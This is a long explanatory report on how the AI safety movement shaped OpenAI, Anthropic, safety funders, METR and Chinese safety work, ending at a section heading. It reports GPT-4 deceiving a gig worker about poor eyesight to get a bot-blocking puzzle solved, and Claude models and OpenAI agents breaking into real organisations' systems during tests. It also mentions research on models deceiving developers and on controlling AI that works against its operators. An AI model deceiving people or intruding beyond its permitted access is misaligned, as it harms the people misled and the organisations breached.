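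At the trial in April 2026, Musk testified that OpenAI began when Google's co-founder Larry Page called him a "speciesist" for caring more about humans than about machines, as Fortune (2026) reported. He also complained that Google had all the money, computers and talent in 2015, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Musk was the plaintiff and needed the jury to believe in his motives. He argued that only people with no interest in profit could keep AI from killing everyone, and later acknowledged that his own AI company, xAI, is a for-profit, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). The emails are better evidence than his testimony because the men wrote them before they had anything to dispute, and the emails confirm the fear of Google.

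They also confirm that the founders took safety seriously on paper. In November 2015 Altman planned bylaws requiring the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity. But the founders were competing from the day they announced the company, 11 December 2015. Altman heard that morning that DeepMind was about to make huge counteroffers to his new staff, and asked Musk whether he could raise everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Two months later Musk wrote that they would either get the best people in the world or "get whipped by Deepmind".

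OpenAI's founders meant to share their technology widely so that nobody could monopolise it. The first serious objection from inside the community came within a week of OpenAI's launch, in Scott Alexander's essay *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) on Slate Star Codex. Alexander agreed that sharing made sense if AI improved slowly and was easy to control. But he argued that if it improved in a sudden jump, the most careless person with access to the research would be the first to take the dangerous step. Someone whose name is redacted in the archive sent Musk the essay in January 2016. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, replied to Musk that the company should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was still the right policy for the time being because it helped with recruitment. Musk answered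 "Yup". So within a month of the launch, the founders had privately agreed to eventually give up the policy that was supposed to make their company safer than Google.

### The $30 million grant

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy announced a grant of $30 million to OpenAI over three years. According to Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017), the foundation expected most of the benefit to come from a partnership with OpenAI, and much less from the research the money would fund. Karnofsky would join the board, visit about once a week and, with one other director, oversee the company's work on safety and governance. The foundation reasoned, with good foresight, that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than any organisation that worked only on risk.

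The foundation also disclosed that two OpenAI employees, Amodei and Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. These ties made it hard for the foundation to judge OpenAI impartially.

Ben Hoffman, a blogger who had also once shared a house with Christiano, thought the foundation had paid too much. Hoffman (2017) wrote in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* that the grant was larger than all of the foundation's other AI safety grants combined. He argued that OpenAI didn't need the money, so it must have wanted the endorsement. In his view, Open Philanthropy took the seat and thereby told everyone who trusted it that OpenAI was a safety project.

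It is harder to tell than Hoffman assumed whether OpenAI needed the money. The founders had announced $1 billion in commitments, a figure Musk chose because $100 million would sound hopeless compared with what Google and Facebook were spending. He promised to cover whatever others didn't provide. According to an OpenAI post covered by Fortune (2024), the non-profit eventually raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. If the second figure includes Open Philanthropy's grant, the foundation supplied roughly a fifth of the total.

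The funder's side of the story appears in a forum thread, *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat?* A commenter, apparently Moskovitz, had reviewed the 2016 correspondence and talked to Karnofsky. He put the chance that OpenAI would not have started without the grant at "effectively 0%". He thought that without it, OpenAI would most likely have run short of money sooner and so created its profit-making arm before 2019. If he is right, the grant slightly delayed OpenAI's move into commerce.

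Another participant answered with a model that treats research as drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and 1 ball in 100 is a breakthrough. The chance of at least one breakthrough in *n* draws is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That chance is 74% with the roughly $135 million that OpenAI raised and 65% without the $30 million grant, so the grant would have added 9 percentage points. But if OpenAI could have called on the full $1 billion, a breakthrough was practically certain with or without the grant. The commenter on the funder's side rejected the comparison because, as a board member of another AI laboratory, he had seen investors pay for a good story and small milestones along the way. He also counted the founders' pledges as a reserve. Musk's part of that reserve was unreliable, since he left the board in 2018 having given a small fraction of what he had offered to cover.

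In 2017 Open Philanthropy said it would ask whether the partnership had concretely changed what OpenAI did. The same commenter answered that influence on a board is hard to establish, but said Karnofsky had made room for safety and governance concerns and had encouraged the other leaders to spend time on them. This account, which comes from the funder's side, is a modest claim for a board seat that the foundation had called the main reason for the grant.

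### Hoffman's argument about a race

Hoffman's larger objection was to OpenAI's existence. In *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, he assumed that making an AI powerful is easier than making it safe. A laboratory two years ahead of everyone else can spend a year checking a dangerous system and still finish first. If a rival were only six months behind, the laboratory would lose its lead by spending that year on checks. Each laboratory also trusts itself more than the other, so when one hurries, the other has a reason to hurry too. He argued that OpenAI had turned DeepMind from a clear leader into a competitor, and that by publishing its results it was helping others to join in.

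The argument depends on a fast takeoff, in which an AI improves itself so quickly that people get only one chance to make it safe. Hoffman thought it more likely that neither laboratory was working on anything relevant to superintelligence. In that case, he argued, OpenAI was mostly taking money, attention and recruits from places like MIRI. His guess about the laboratories' work now looks wrong, so the race argument is the more important half of his essay. He also wrote that nobody he had met in the AI risk community would defend OpenAI's original plan as their own opinion.

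His commenters disputed the idea of a race between two laboratories, since Google Brain, Facebook's AI laboratory, Microsoft and Baidu had all started before OpenAI. One commenter thought that AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had done far more to start a race, because Go is central to Korean, Japanese and Chinese culture and governments there would not want another humiliation. Another argued that people would take safety more seriously from an organisation that did leading research than they ever had from MIRI.

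OpenAI's later conduct fits Hoffman's picture of rivalry, except that Hoffman had feared openness would create competitors and Altman hoped to use it to prevent them. On 1 October 2022 Altman told the board that he wanted to release a language model about as capable as GPT-3 that would run on consumer hardware, before the company Stability or anyone else did. He expected this to discourage similar releases and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Fewer competitors might have meant a slower race, but Altman was by then presenting openness to the board as a commercial tactic.

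### The week the board lost control

In 2023, the non-profit's board still legally controlled OpenAI, including the profit-making arm through which Microsoft had invested billions. Karnofsky had left the board in 2021, the year his wife co-founded Anthropic. Helen Toner, a policy researcher who had once worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board that same year. Another director, Tasha McCauley, sat on the board of a charity at the centre of effective altruism. Two of the six directors therefore had ties to the movement, and they could outvote Altman if two others agreed with them.

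On 17 November 2023, Toner, McCauley, Sutskever and Adam D'Angelo, the head of the website Quora, dismissed Altman. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with the board, but gave the public no examples. Microsoft offered to hire him and anyone who followed. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. The company had been arranging for employees to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, so many of them stood to lose a lot of money. Five days after the dismissal, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Toner and McCauley left the board, and D'Angelo stayed.

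There is little evidence that this was a revolt by effective altruists who thought AI was moving too fast, though many people remember it that way. A law firm hired by the new board to review the affair concluded in March 2024 that the cause was a breakdown of trust, and that the directors had not acted out of concern about product safety. The new board may have had an interest in that finding, but testimony at the 2026 trial supports the same conclusion. According to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit as jury unanimously rules his claims were filed too late*, Sutskever had spent months collecting evidence of what he called a pattern of deception, and five witnesses described Altman as dishonest. Sutskever was a founder of the company and did not need a movement's influence to distrust Altman.

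Safety was still part of the background, because directors can't oversee risks that nobody tells them about. Toner later said the board learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. She and Altman had also fallen out over *Decoding Intentions* (Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, 2023), a policy paper that compared OpenAI's release of ChatGPT unfavourably with Anthropic's decision to hold back its own chatbot.

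The directors had the right to dismiss Altman, but they needed staff, computers and money to run OpenAI without him, and the people who provided these preferred him. They also had no successor whom the employees would accept. A public explanation might have helped, though employees who were about to become rich would have been hard to persuade. By 2026 the sums had grown further. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified that his stake was worth nearly $30 billion, and Sutskever put his own at about $7 billion, according to the Miami Herald. Insiders who rely on a formal veto in a company like this one will probably be able to use it at most once.

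In May 2026, an advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims, as Fortune (2026) reported. The trial therefore didn't settle whether Altman and Brockman had betrayed the founding mission.

Safety staff had been leaving OpenAI for years before the crisis, and more left afterwards. In July 2023 the company had promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on how to control superhuman AI. The team's co-leaders, Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded it. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He then joined Anthropic, as many of his former colleagues already had.

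### Anthropic's plan to compete and be careful

Dario Amodei had led research at OpenAI, including the work on GPT-3. He left at the end of 2020 with his sister Daniela and several colleagues, and they founded Anthropic in early 2021. Its first outside money came largely from people worried about AI risk. Tallinn led a $124 million round in May 2021, and Moskovitz took part. Bankman-Fried led a $580 million round in April 2022, with about $500 million coming from his companies. Some of the money in the two rounds came from investors with no connection to the movement, such as Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt.

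FTX collapsed seven months after the second round, and its bankruptcy estate sold its Anthropic shares in 2024. By then Anthropic had much larger backers, as Amazon had agreed in 2023 to invest up to $4 billion and Google up to $2 billion. Anthropic would have had trouble reaching that point without the earlier money, because few ordinary investors in 2021 would have funded a new laboratory with no product. The defense that others would have provided the money anyway is therefore weaker for these early investments than for Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI.

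Anthropic set out its theory in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023). Some dangers appear only in the most capable models, so people who want to study them need such models. These models are expensive, and Anthropic pays for them by selling products. If it shows that it can sell good products while taking precautions, customers, employees and regulators will expect the same from its rivals. Dario Amodei calls this a race to the top. The plan works only if Anthropic stays near the front, so its safety strategy requires it to make AI more capable.

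The founders recognised the danger in this. In 2022 Dario Amodei said Anthropic should build models close to the best available, but should not race ahead, train larger models than others or add to the excitement about such models. The company seems to have kept to these limits at first. By its own account, it trained the first version of Claude, its chatbot, in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Anthropic began selling Claude in March 2023, and a year later it announced a model that it claimed was better than its competitors' on most common tests. In February 2026 investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion.

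Anthropic made a real sacrifice by holding Claude back, since it might have had ChatGPT's success. But the delay gave the world at most about half a year, and OpenAI did not follow Anthropic's example. Anthropic's limit on racing ahead lasted about two years.

### The promise to pause

The best example of a norm that others did follow is the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic published in September 2023. It borrowed its structure from the safety levels that biologists use for dangerous germs. As its models grew, Anthropic would test them for abilities such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Each level of ability required stronger safeguards against misuse and theft of the model. Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models if one was about to reach a level before the safeguards for it were ready, and not to resume until they were. The group that became METR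 had helped develop the idea. It began inside the research centre that Christiano founded after leaving OpenAI.

Anthropic's rivals soon copied its policy. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published a similar document in May 2024. That same month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish risk limits and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those limits. Anthropic doesn't deserve all the credit, because the British government had asked companies to describe such policies before its own AI summit in November 2023, and researchers outside Anthropic had developed many of the ideas. Still, Anthropic had a working version to show, and its largest competitors published documents with the same basic structure. This is probably the clearest success for the theory.

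The policy also seems to have changed Anthropic's own behavior. In May 2025 Anthropic put stronger safeguards on its Claude Opus 4 model, saying it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The safeguards cost money and occasionally blocked harmless questions. Anthropic ran the tests that triggered them, so we have only its word for this, but a company that only wanted good publicity would be unlikely to announce that its model might help people make such weapons.

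The promise to pause, the most demanding part of the policy, never faced such a test. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that stopping alone would leave the field to less careful developers. Instead, it promised to publish regular reports on its models' risks, along with plans for reducing them.

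The argument is reasonable on its own terms. If one of five equally advanced companies stops, the other four carry on, and the one that cared most about safety loses its influence. But a company expects to need a pause most when its rivals are close behind and everyone is hurrying, and the new policy lets it continue under those conditions. Hoffman's 2017 argument was about the same situation. In April 2025, OpenAI had already reserved the right to relax its own requirements if a competitor released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. With exceptions like these, each company's restraint depends on the least careful of its serious rivals, which a norm set by the most careful company was supposed to prevent.

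The change shows how little outsiders can rely on a voluntary promise when making plans. Some people had chosen to work at Anthropic, or to defend it, because of its promise, and they had no way to hold the company to it. The change doesn't prove that Anthropic had acted in bad faith in 2023. Its leaders may have expected governments to make such rules binding within a few years, but no government had required companies to pause.

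On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during badly configured security tests that went back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that a harmful software package made by one of the models ran on 15 systems. Anthropic was meant to show others how to test dangerous models safely, but it had made the same general kind of error as OpenAI, whose agents broke into Hugging Face that month. Anthropic's disclosure came about two weeks after Hugging Face announced that break-in, so it may have looked for such cases because of OpenAI's trouble.

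Anthropic then stopped its external cybersecurity tests and, for several weeks, some of its riskier training, as it reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It had already deleted its promise to pause, and it decided for itself what to stop and for how long. OpenAI, which did not have Anthropic's reputation for caution, also paused training that summer. A public accident seems to have influenced both companies more than any written policy, although staff who had spent years thinking about such accidents probably made it easier to stop. Amodei went further in September, publishing an essay that called for the whole industry to control its pace.

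### Would others have raced anyway?

One argument that the movement changed little is that someone would have trained very large language models even if OpenAI had never existed. Google owned DeepMind and Google Brain, had more money than any newcomer, and employed the researchers who in 2017 invented the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models. Facebook and Baidu were also hiring, and computers were getting cheaper regardless of the movement. Without OpenAI, some of the people training these models would have cared much less about catastrophe. Many defenders of the two companies regard this as their strongest point, because they would rather have an industry led by people who at least worry about losing control than by financiers or companies that had never heard of the problem.

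The best reply is what happened at Google between 2021 and 2023. Google announced its LaMDA chatbot in May 2021 but didn't release it to the general public, partly because it feared for its reputation. Ten weeks after ChatGPT came out, Google announced a rival product, Bard. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he wanted people to know that his company had made Google dance. Google would have kept doing the research without OpenAI, but it had been in no hurry to sell the result. Competition to sell products attracts customers, investors and new competitors in a way that competition to publish research doesn't.

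People who worried about AI also did some of the research that made a race attractive. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), written at OpenAI by a team that included Dario Amodei and others who soon founded Anthropic, found that language models improve predictably as developers make them larger and train them with more data and computing power. This gave investors a rough idea of what their money would buy. Someone else would have found the pattern, and researchers at Baidu had published an early version in 2017, but OpenAI acted on it first and on the largest scale. The movement probably brought today's systems forward by a year or more. Nobody can say exactly how much, but for the figure to be several years, Google would have had to hold back LaMDA for much longer than a large company usually ignores a promising product.

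Some of the safety research would clearly have happened elsewhere. In 2017 Christiano, Amodei and colleagues published a method for training a system on people's judgements about which of two behaviours is better, so that nobody has to write down a precise goal. Legg and Leike, then both at DeepMind, were among the co-authors, so a second laboratory was already interested in the problem. The method, one of the movement's most useful contributions to safety, later helped turn language models from machines that continue a text into assistants that follow instructions. ChatGPT depended on it, which also makes it one of the movement's largest contributions to the AI race.

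Later work is harder to replace. Anthropic has spent heavily on studying whether its own models deceive their developers, and has published results that embarrassed it. A university could not have done this in 2023 or 2024 without access to the models, and a company with no prior interest in the subject would have had little reason to pay for it. But such research is also more necessary because these companies made the models more capable so quickly. A defender has to argue that the research is worth more than the lost time, which depends on how much safety researchers could have done with an extra year and weaker models. Karnofsky, who is now at Anthropic, accepts that faster progress is bad if nothing else changes, but disagrees with the critics about how much else did change.

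The way AI companies have been founded also counts against the movement. People worried about Google founded OpenAI, and people worried about OpenAI founded Anthropic. Musk, who had left OpenAI, started xAI in 2023, and Sutskever started Safe Superintelligence in 2024. Each founder distrusted the existing laboratories, and each added a competitor that the others had to watch. Daniel Filan told the *Big Picture AI Safety* interviewers that if people who were very worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, you might think something was going wrong.

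Filan's comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic, because AI might become safer when careful people build it, and nobody thinks that about drilling for oil. But even someone who believes this about AI should count what OpenAI lost when the Amodeis left. They took with them many of the employees who cared most about safety and who might have listened to the board in November 2023. Three years after they left, more than nine in ten of OpenAI's staff signed the letter calling for Altman's return.

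## Research training and evaluation groups that depend on one main funder

More than a thousand people worked full time on AI risk in 2025, up from a few dozen in 2017. The 2025 figure comes from estimates of how many people each safety organisation employs. The same method gives about 400 for 2022, of whom 300 were technical researchers. By September 2025, the number of technical researchers had doubled to about 600, and the number of people in policy, forecasting and advocacy had grown fivefold to about 500.

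These estimates are rough. They leave out many university researchers and Chinese groups, and they include people at broad institutes who spend little time on catastrophic risk. 80,000 Hours thinks the AI industry is growing even faster, in staff and money, so safety researchers are probably becoming a smaller share of the people working on AI.

### What the training programmes produced

Some of this growth would have happened anyway, because ChatGPT made the subject famous. When Coefficient Giving surveyed several hundred people in the field, over 60% named a specific field-building project as one of the most important factors in choosing their path. That is good evidence that people value these projects, but weaker evidence that they would be doing something else if the projects didn't exist. Coefficient also funds many such projects, so it had a stake in the answer.

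Stanford students started MATS as a part-time project. MATS reports that about four in five of its alumni now work in AI safety, and some have founded organisations, including Hobbhahn's Apollo Research. In that figure, a job on a safety team at Anthropic counts the same as a job at a non-profit, although people in the field disagree strongly about whether the two do equal good.

BlueDot Impact reaches a broader group of people, about one in seven of whom now work full time in the field. The share may be higher among early students. EA Crux Project's *Field Building Analysis*, a wiki page that collects figures from elsewhere, gives 37% for those who took a BlueDot course in 2022. These students have had longer to find jobs, and were probably keener, since few people had heard of AI safety before ChatGPT.

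BlueDot has seven staff, and 80,000 Hours thinks each of them has probably contributed more than they would have in a job without this multiplier effect. That is easy to accept if BlueDot is responsible for nearly 100 extra careers, or about 14 per employee, but harder if it is responsible for only ten, or 1.4 per employee, which is hardly more than the one career each of them gave up.

Training has since grown fast. Kairos and Constellation, two field-building organisations, expect around 2,000 people to complete AI safety research fellowships in 2026, nearly twice as many as the field employed in 2025. They expect only about 300 people to complete fellowships in other kinds of work. But organisations struggle to find people who can run things. IAPS, a think tank, received thousands of applications for one round of a three-month policy fellowship, but only a few qualified people applied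 for a job helping to run it.

### Graduates who join AI companies

The non-profits can't hire 2,000 research fellows a year, and AI companies pay far better. About 90 of the roughly 620 technical safety researchers in the 2025 estimates, or one in seven, work at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The figure of 90 is probably too low, since it includes only 40 people at Anthropic. The estimates also cover the whole workforce, and the share among recent graduates could be quite different.

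People who favour working inside companies see these jobs as the purpose of the training, because insiders can study unreleased models and may help to delay a risky release. Critics object that charities are paying to train staff for some of the richest companies in the world. They also point out that safety research can make a product better, as the method behind ChatGPT did, and that employees who own shares have a growing reason to think well of their employer.

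The right reading depends on who, if anyone, would otherwise have had the graduates' jobs. If Anthropic would have hired an equally skilled person who didn't care about catastrophic risk for the same safety post, the programme changed the company's culture but hardly changed its speed. If the post would have stayed empty, the company gained a researcher, and whether that was good depends on what that researcher worked on. Graduates moving to product teams after a year or two would be the clearest sign that the critics are right.

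80,000 Hours acknowledges that some people think the AI safety field has had a mostly negative effect so far, because it drew attention to AI's economic potential or made safety look like a liberal cause. It advises people with this view to support only the work they think is good. A donor can follow that advice more easily than a training programme can, because a programme doesn't control where its students later work.

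### How much of the field Coefficient pays for

Coefficient granted a little over $100 million a year between January 2024 and late 2025. EA Crux Project puts all philanthropic funding for AI safety at $110 million to $130 million in 2024, which would make Coefficient's share at least three quarters. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimates that Western donors now give $250 million to $600 million a year, which would make it between a sixth and two fifths. Neither comparison is reliable, because the years differ and there is no agreement on which grants count as AI safety. Coefficient is the largest funder on any of these estimates, but it may not provide most of the money.

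Individual groups can depend much more heavily on Coefficient. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood Research, which studies how to prevent damage from AI systems that may be working against their operators, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient. Redwood was one of the two outside groups that OpenAI brought in after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Because Coefficient had paid for years of research on this kind of problem, OpenAI had more qualified people to call, much as field-builders who make the supply argument had hoped.

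But Coefficient's money comes mainly from Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, who invested early in Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival. Forbes India's *Change agents* puts their stake at an estimated $500 million. In early 2025 they moved it into a non-profit vehicle, so that any large profit would go to charity and, in Tuna's words, to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". They can no longer get personally richer from Anthropic's success, but they still have a charitable motive to want it, because the more Anthropic is worth, the more they can give away.

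A group that Coefficient rejects can apply to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Tallinn finances. Shapira (2026) reports in *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!* that the fund planned to give away $20 million to $40 million in 2026. Shapira is one of six people who recommend grants in the fund's main round, and six others advise on two smaller rounds, so one person's taste matters less at this fund. Mowshowitz, who has also advised the fund, wrote in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that he struggled to find worthy applicants in 2021, but that by 2025 there were more good ones than the fund could support as they grew.

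In September 2026 Coefficient Giving began looking for founders to start ambitious new AI safety organisations. *Project Tailwind* says there are critical problems "that no one owns". This could widen the field, since a donor who only picks among applications will mostly see what established groups already do. It also gives Coefficient, the largest funder, more say over which problems the field works on next.

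### The fund that closed after nine months

For most of 2022 the field had another very large donor, Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund. It launched in February and said it would give away at least $100 million that year, and possibly up to $1 billion. By September it had committed about $160 million to AI safety, pandemic preparedness and other causes. Its staff resigned on 10 November, and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day.

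The staff warned that the fund probably could not honour many of its promises. People who had left jobs or hired colleagues because they had been promised a grant suddenly had no income. Those who had already received their money might have to return it, because a bankruptcy court can reclaim payments that a company made shortly before it failed. The Alignment Research Center, which Christiano had founded, said it would return a $1.25 million grant because it believed the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors. Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed 80,000 Hours, later agreed to pay back about $27 million.

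Campos and Schiff conclude that a movement with a few rich donors takes on the risks those donors bring, and that a broader base of support might make it more resilient. In the short run, though, FTX's failure left the field more dependent on another large donor, because Open Philanthropy invited applications from people who had lost FTX funding.

### METR, which measures what AI systems can do

METR, the best-known evaluation group, began as a team at the Alignment Research Center. Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI, built the team to find out whether new models had dangerous abilities. In early 2023 it tested GPT-4 and Claude before their release. It found that GPT-4 could not effectively acquire money or copy itself to other computers. In one test, however, the model told a gig worker that it had poor eyesight and persuaded the worker to solve a puzzle meant to block bots. The team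 became a separate non-profit at the end of 2023 and took the name METR.

METR's connections are as close as any in the field. Several of its researchers came from the leading AI companies, and others from Coefficient, 80,000 Hours and Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, according to Transformer. Christiano went on to lead safety work at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and is married to a senior adviser at Coefficient.

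But METR has no obvious main funder. It is funded by donations, and the largest award it has announced, about $17 million in 2024, came through the Audacious Project, a programme run by the conference organisation TED that brings many donors together. METR says it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although they have given it free access to models and computing. It probably depends most on the access to models, because a company can stop sharing unreleased models with an evaluator it dislikes, and a rich donor can't replace that access. Selznick's account of co-optation fits this dependence on companies better than it fits METR's funding.

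People who distrust one another still use METR's results, partly because anyone can see how it gets them. Its main measure, introduced in March 2025, is the time horizon. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to a model. It then fits a curve to the model's successes and failures and finds the length of task at which the model would succeed half the time. The curve has the form

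p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−b × d))

where *p* is the chance of success, *d* is how many times you would have to double the task's length to reach the time horizon, and *b* is how sharply the model's success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a horizon of one hour and *b* is 0.8. A 15-minute task is two doublings short of an hour, so *d* is 2 and the model succeeds about 83% of the time. For a four-hour task *d* is −2, and it succeeds about 17% of the time.

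A model with a one-hour horizon can't necessarily do an hour of anyone's job, because the tasks have clear instructions and METR can score them automatically, while real work often has neither. Still, a minister or an investor can understand a measure expressed in hours. Companies cite it to show progress, British government researchers have adopted similar measures, and campaigners use the rising curve to argue that time is short.

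Sceptics of AI also cite a METR result. In July 2025 METR published a randomised trial in which 16 experienced programmers worked on their own projects, sometimes with AI tools and sometimes without. They took 19% longer with the tools, although they believed they had been faster. The trial tested tools from early 2025, so it is a poor guide to what programmers can do with current ones. It is better evidence of METR's independence, because an organisation controlled by the companies that sell the tools, or by donors who fear rapid progress, would have had reasons not to publish a result that suited neither group.

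METR's independence matters more now that companies turn to it after accidents. It investigated the Hugging Face break-in alongside Redwood.

### When company shares pay for the checks

Stan reports that Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient, expects AI fortunes to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. This modelled projection covers every cause and assumed that both Anthropic and OpenAI would go public. Anthropic had done so by late November 2026, according to Chen's *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026). Much of the money will go to causes other than AI safety. Observer's *How A.I.'s Most Powerful Backers Are Preparing for Its Consequences* (2026) describes AI fortunes paying for disease research and university computing, among other things. But the AI safety field is so small that even 2% of $40 billion would exceed ChinaTalk's highest estimate of its current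 funding.

Some effective altruists fear that people who got rich at AI companies will fund the groups that test those companies. Their movement persuaded people to work on AI safety, and some of them took jobs at companies such as Anthropic, which became enormously valuable and made their staff rich. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and many employees plan to donate as well. They will probably give through advisers and foundations they already know, and some of the money will reach groups that test Anthropic and other AI companies.

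A donor who made a fortune at Anthropic probably thinks that careful companies should stay at the frontier. Such a donor will value an evaluator whose tests help Anthropic choose its safeguards, but may place less value on a group that wants to stop Anthropic from training larger models. Many employees joined because they already accepted the company's strategy, so they may favour the same groups without discussing it. In *The Flood*, Leicht sees a similar bottleneck in political giving, where only a handful of advocacy organisations in Washington are ready to receive the new money and all have an incentive to protect their own positions.

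Defenders of this funding arrangement can fairly describe it as a community paying for work it believes in. The arrangement does harm only if an evaluator becomes less able to publish a finding that would cost its donors a lot of money, and such a finding may not come up for years. A rise in Anthropic's share of the funding would therefore be evidence of dependence but not of harm. If groups that call for binding limits on AI grew more slowly than other groups, that would be a warning sign, though the reason might be that their work is worse.

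A more direct test would compare evaluators' ratings. If groups whose donors hold Anthropic shares regularly rated Claude safer than a government institute did, but weren't similarly lenient towards OpenAI's models, the pattern would be hard to explain without bias. It would also be worrying if critical reports on Anthropic took longer to appear than those on its rivals.

Tallinn is the best counterexample so far. He led Anthropic's first investment round and is one of its largest shareholders, yet according to Shapira, his fund's priorities include speed limits on training runs, liability laws and global off switches for AI. Some of these would cost Anthropic a lot of money. But Tallinn worried about AI long before he invested in the company, and a 28-year-old engineer whose whole fortune came from Anthropic may be less willing to see it shut down.

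One existing safeguard against dependence on a single funder is the Alignment Project, a research fund that the UK AI Security Institute set up. It has more than £27 million from several sources. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* reports that OpenAI gave the money in February 2026 and said the gift would not influence which projects the fund chose. A company has less control over research when a public body picks the projects, although the company can still decide not to give again. Grants range from £50,000 to £1 million, which suits a university team better than an evaluator with dozens of staff.

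Company auditors have a worse conflict of interest than METR, since the firms they inspect pay them directly. Investors tolerate this because the law gives auditors access to the accounts and punishes them for approving false ones. AI evaluators mostly have no comparable legal right to see a model, and if a donor's influence leads them to miss something, they face no penalty beyond embarrassment.

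The loop also ties independent scrutiny of AI companies to the stock market. Stan argues that this scrutiny is becoming a "derivative" of what those companies are worth. Having several donors offers much less protection than it seems to if their fortunes all rise and fall together. For example, an evaluator might spend $10 million a year, with $4 million from one donor, $3 million from another and $3 million from a government. If both donors hold AI shares, and they cut their gifts by 80% to match an 80% fall in those shares, the evaluator loses $5.6 million. It would lose the same amount if a single donor gave the whole $7 million.

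Chen asked grantmakers how likely the leading companies were to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One answered that it was "not that low" and noted that Claude had estimated 10%. Another thought a crash might matter little, because money for AI safety would be worth much less if AI had stalled. That is true if the shares fall because the technology disappoints, but not if they fall because a government shuts down one company in favour of another, a case Chen raises, since the dangerous work would then continue with fewer people checking it.

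### China, where private donors are almost absent

China has capable AI companies and, by Forbes's count, 539 billionaires, but ChinaTalk reports that independent AI safety work there has basically no money. A 2016 charity law puts charitable work under the Communist Party's leadership. Another 2016 law requires foreign non-profits to register an office or work through an approved Chinese partner, and puts them under the supervision of the security authorities. Over the following years, many Chinese non-profits that had raised 80–90% of their money abroad came to raise that share at home.

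Donations are also much scarcer in China, where charities received about $21 billion in 2023, compared with $557 billion in the United States. Companies gave 77% of the Chinese total, mostly to established causes such as health and education. Individuals gave 67% of the US total, and one or two enthusiastic donors can start a field there, as Moskovitz and Tallinn helped to do.

The Chinese state therefore leads this work through institutions that also have many other tasks. Shanghai AI Lab produces about a tenth of the country's papers on the safety of advanced models and also builds such models. In February 2025 China launched an association that it presents as its counterpart to the British and American safety institutes (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). ChinaTalk found that the association had no staff or budget of its own and consisted of people who already worked at other institutions. AI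 Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* concludes that it mainly represents China in international discussions and can't yet do significant independent research.

Companies pay for safety work when the law requires it. In China, anyone launching a public chatbot must show regulators that it won't break political rules, and ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety* describes vendors who help with the filing. The requirements include a list of at least 10,000 blocked terms. This trade has grown without donors, but a firm that checks whether a chatbot discusses Tiananmen Square has little reason to study whether the chatbot might deceive its developers.

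Chinese research on those dangers is growing anyway. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) reports 57 papers on the safety of advanced AI in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025, with most of the research groups at universities. So a country can produce safety research without a main funder like Coefficient Giving. The comparison can't show how much of this work depends on the Western movement, whose ideas and papers Chinese researchers can read for free.

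Private money seems to matter most for people with unpopular ideas. According to ChinaTalk, a young researcher in the West can join a small non-profit and spend years on a question that neither Washington nor an AI company considers important. Most AI safety questions fit that description in 2019. A Chinese graduate with the same interest competes for an underfunded doctoral place or one of a handful of jobs, and will probably have to pursue the research as a hobby.

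Independent safety checks of AI models are rare in China but possible. Concordia AI, a group based there, publishes safety scores for 47 leading models in Chinese and English, apparently without difficulty, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*. Chinese companies' models rank below those of OpenAI and Anthropic.

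## Advisers and lobbyists in Washington, California and London

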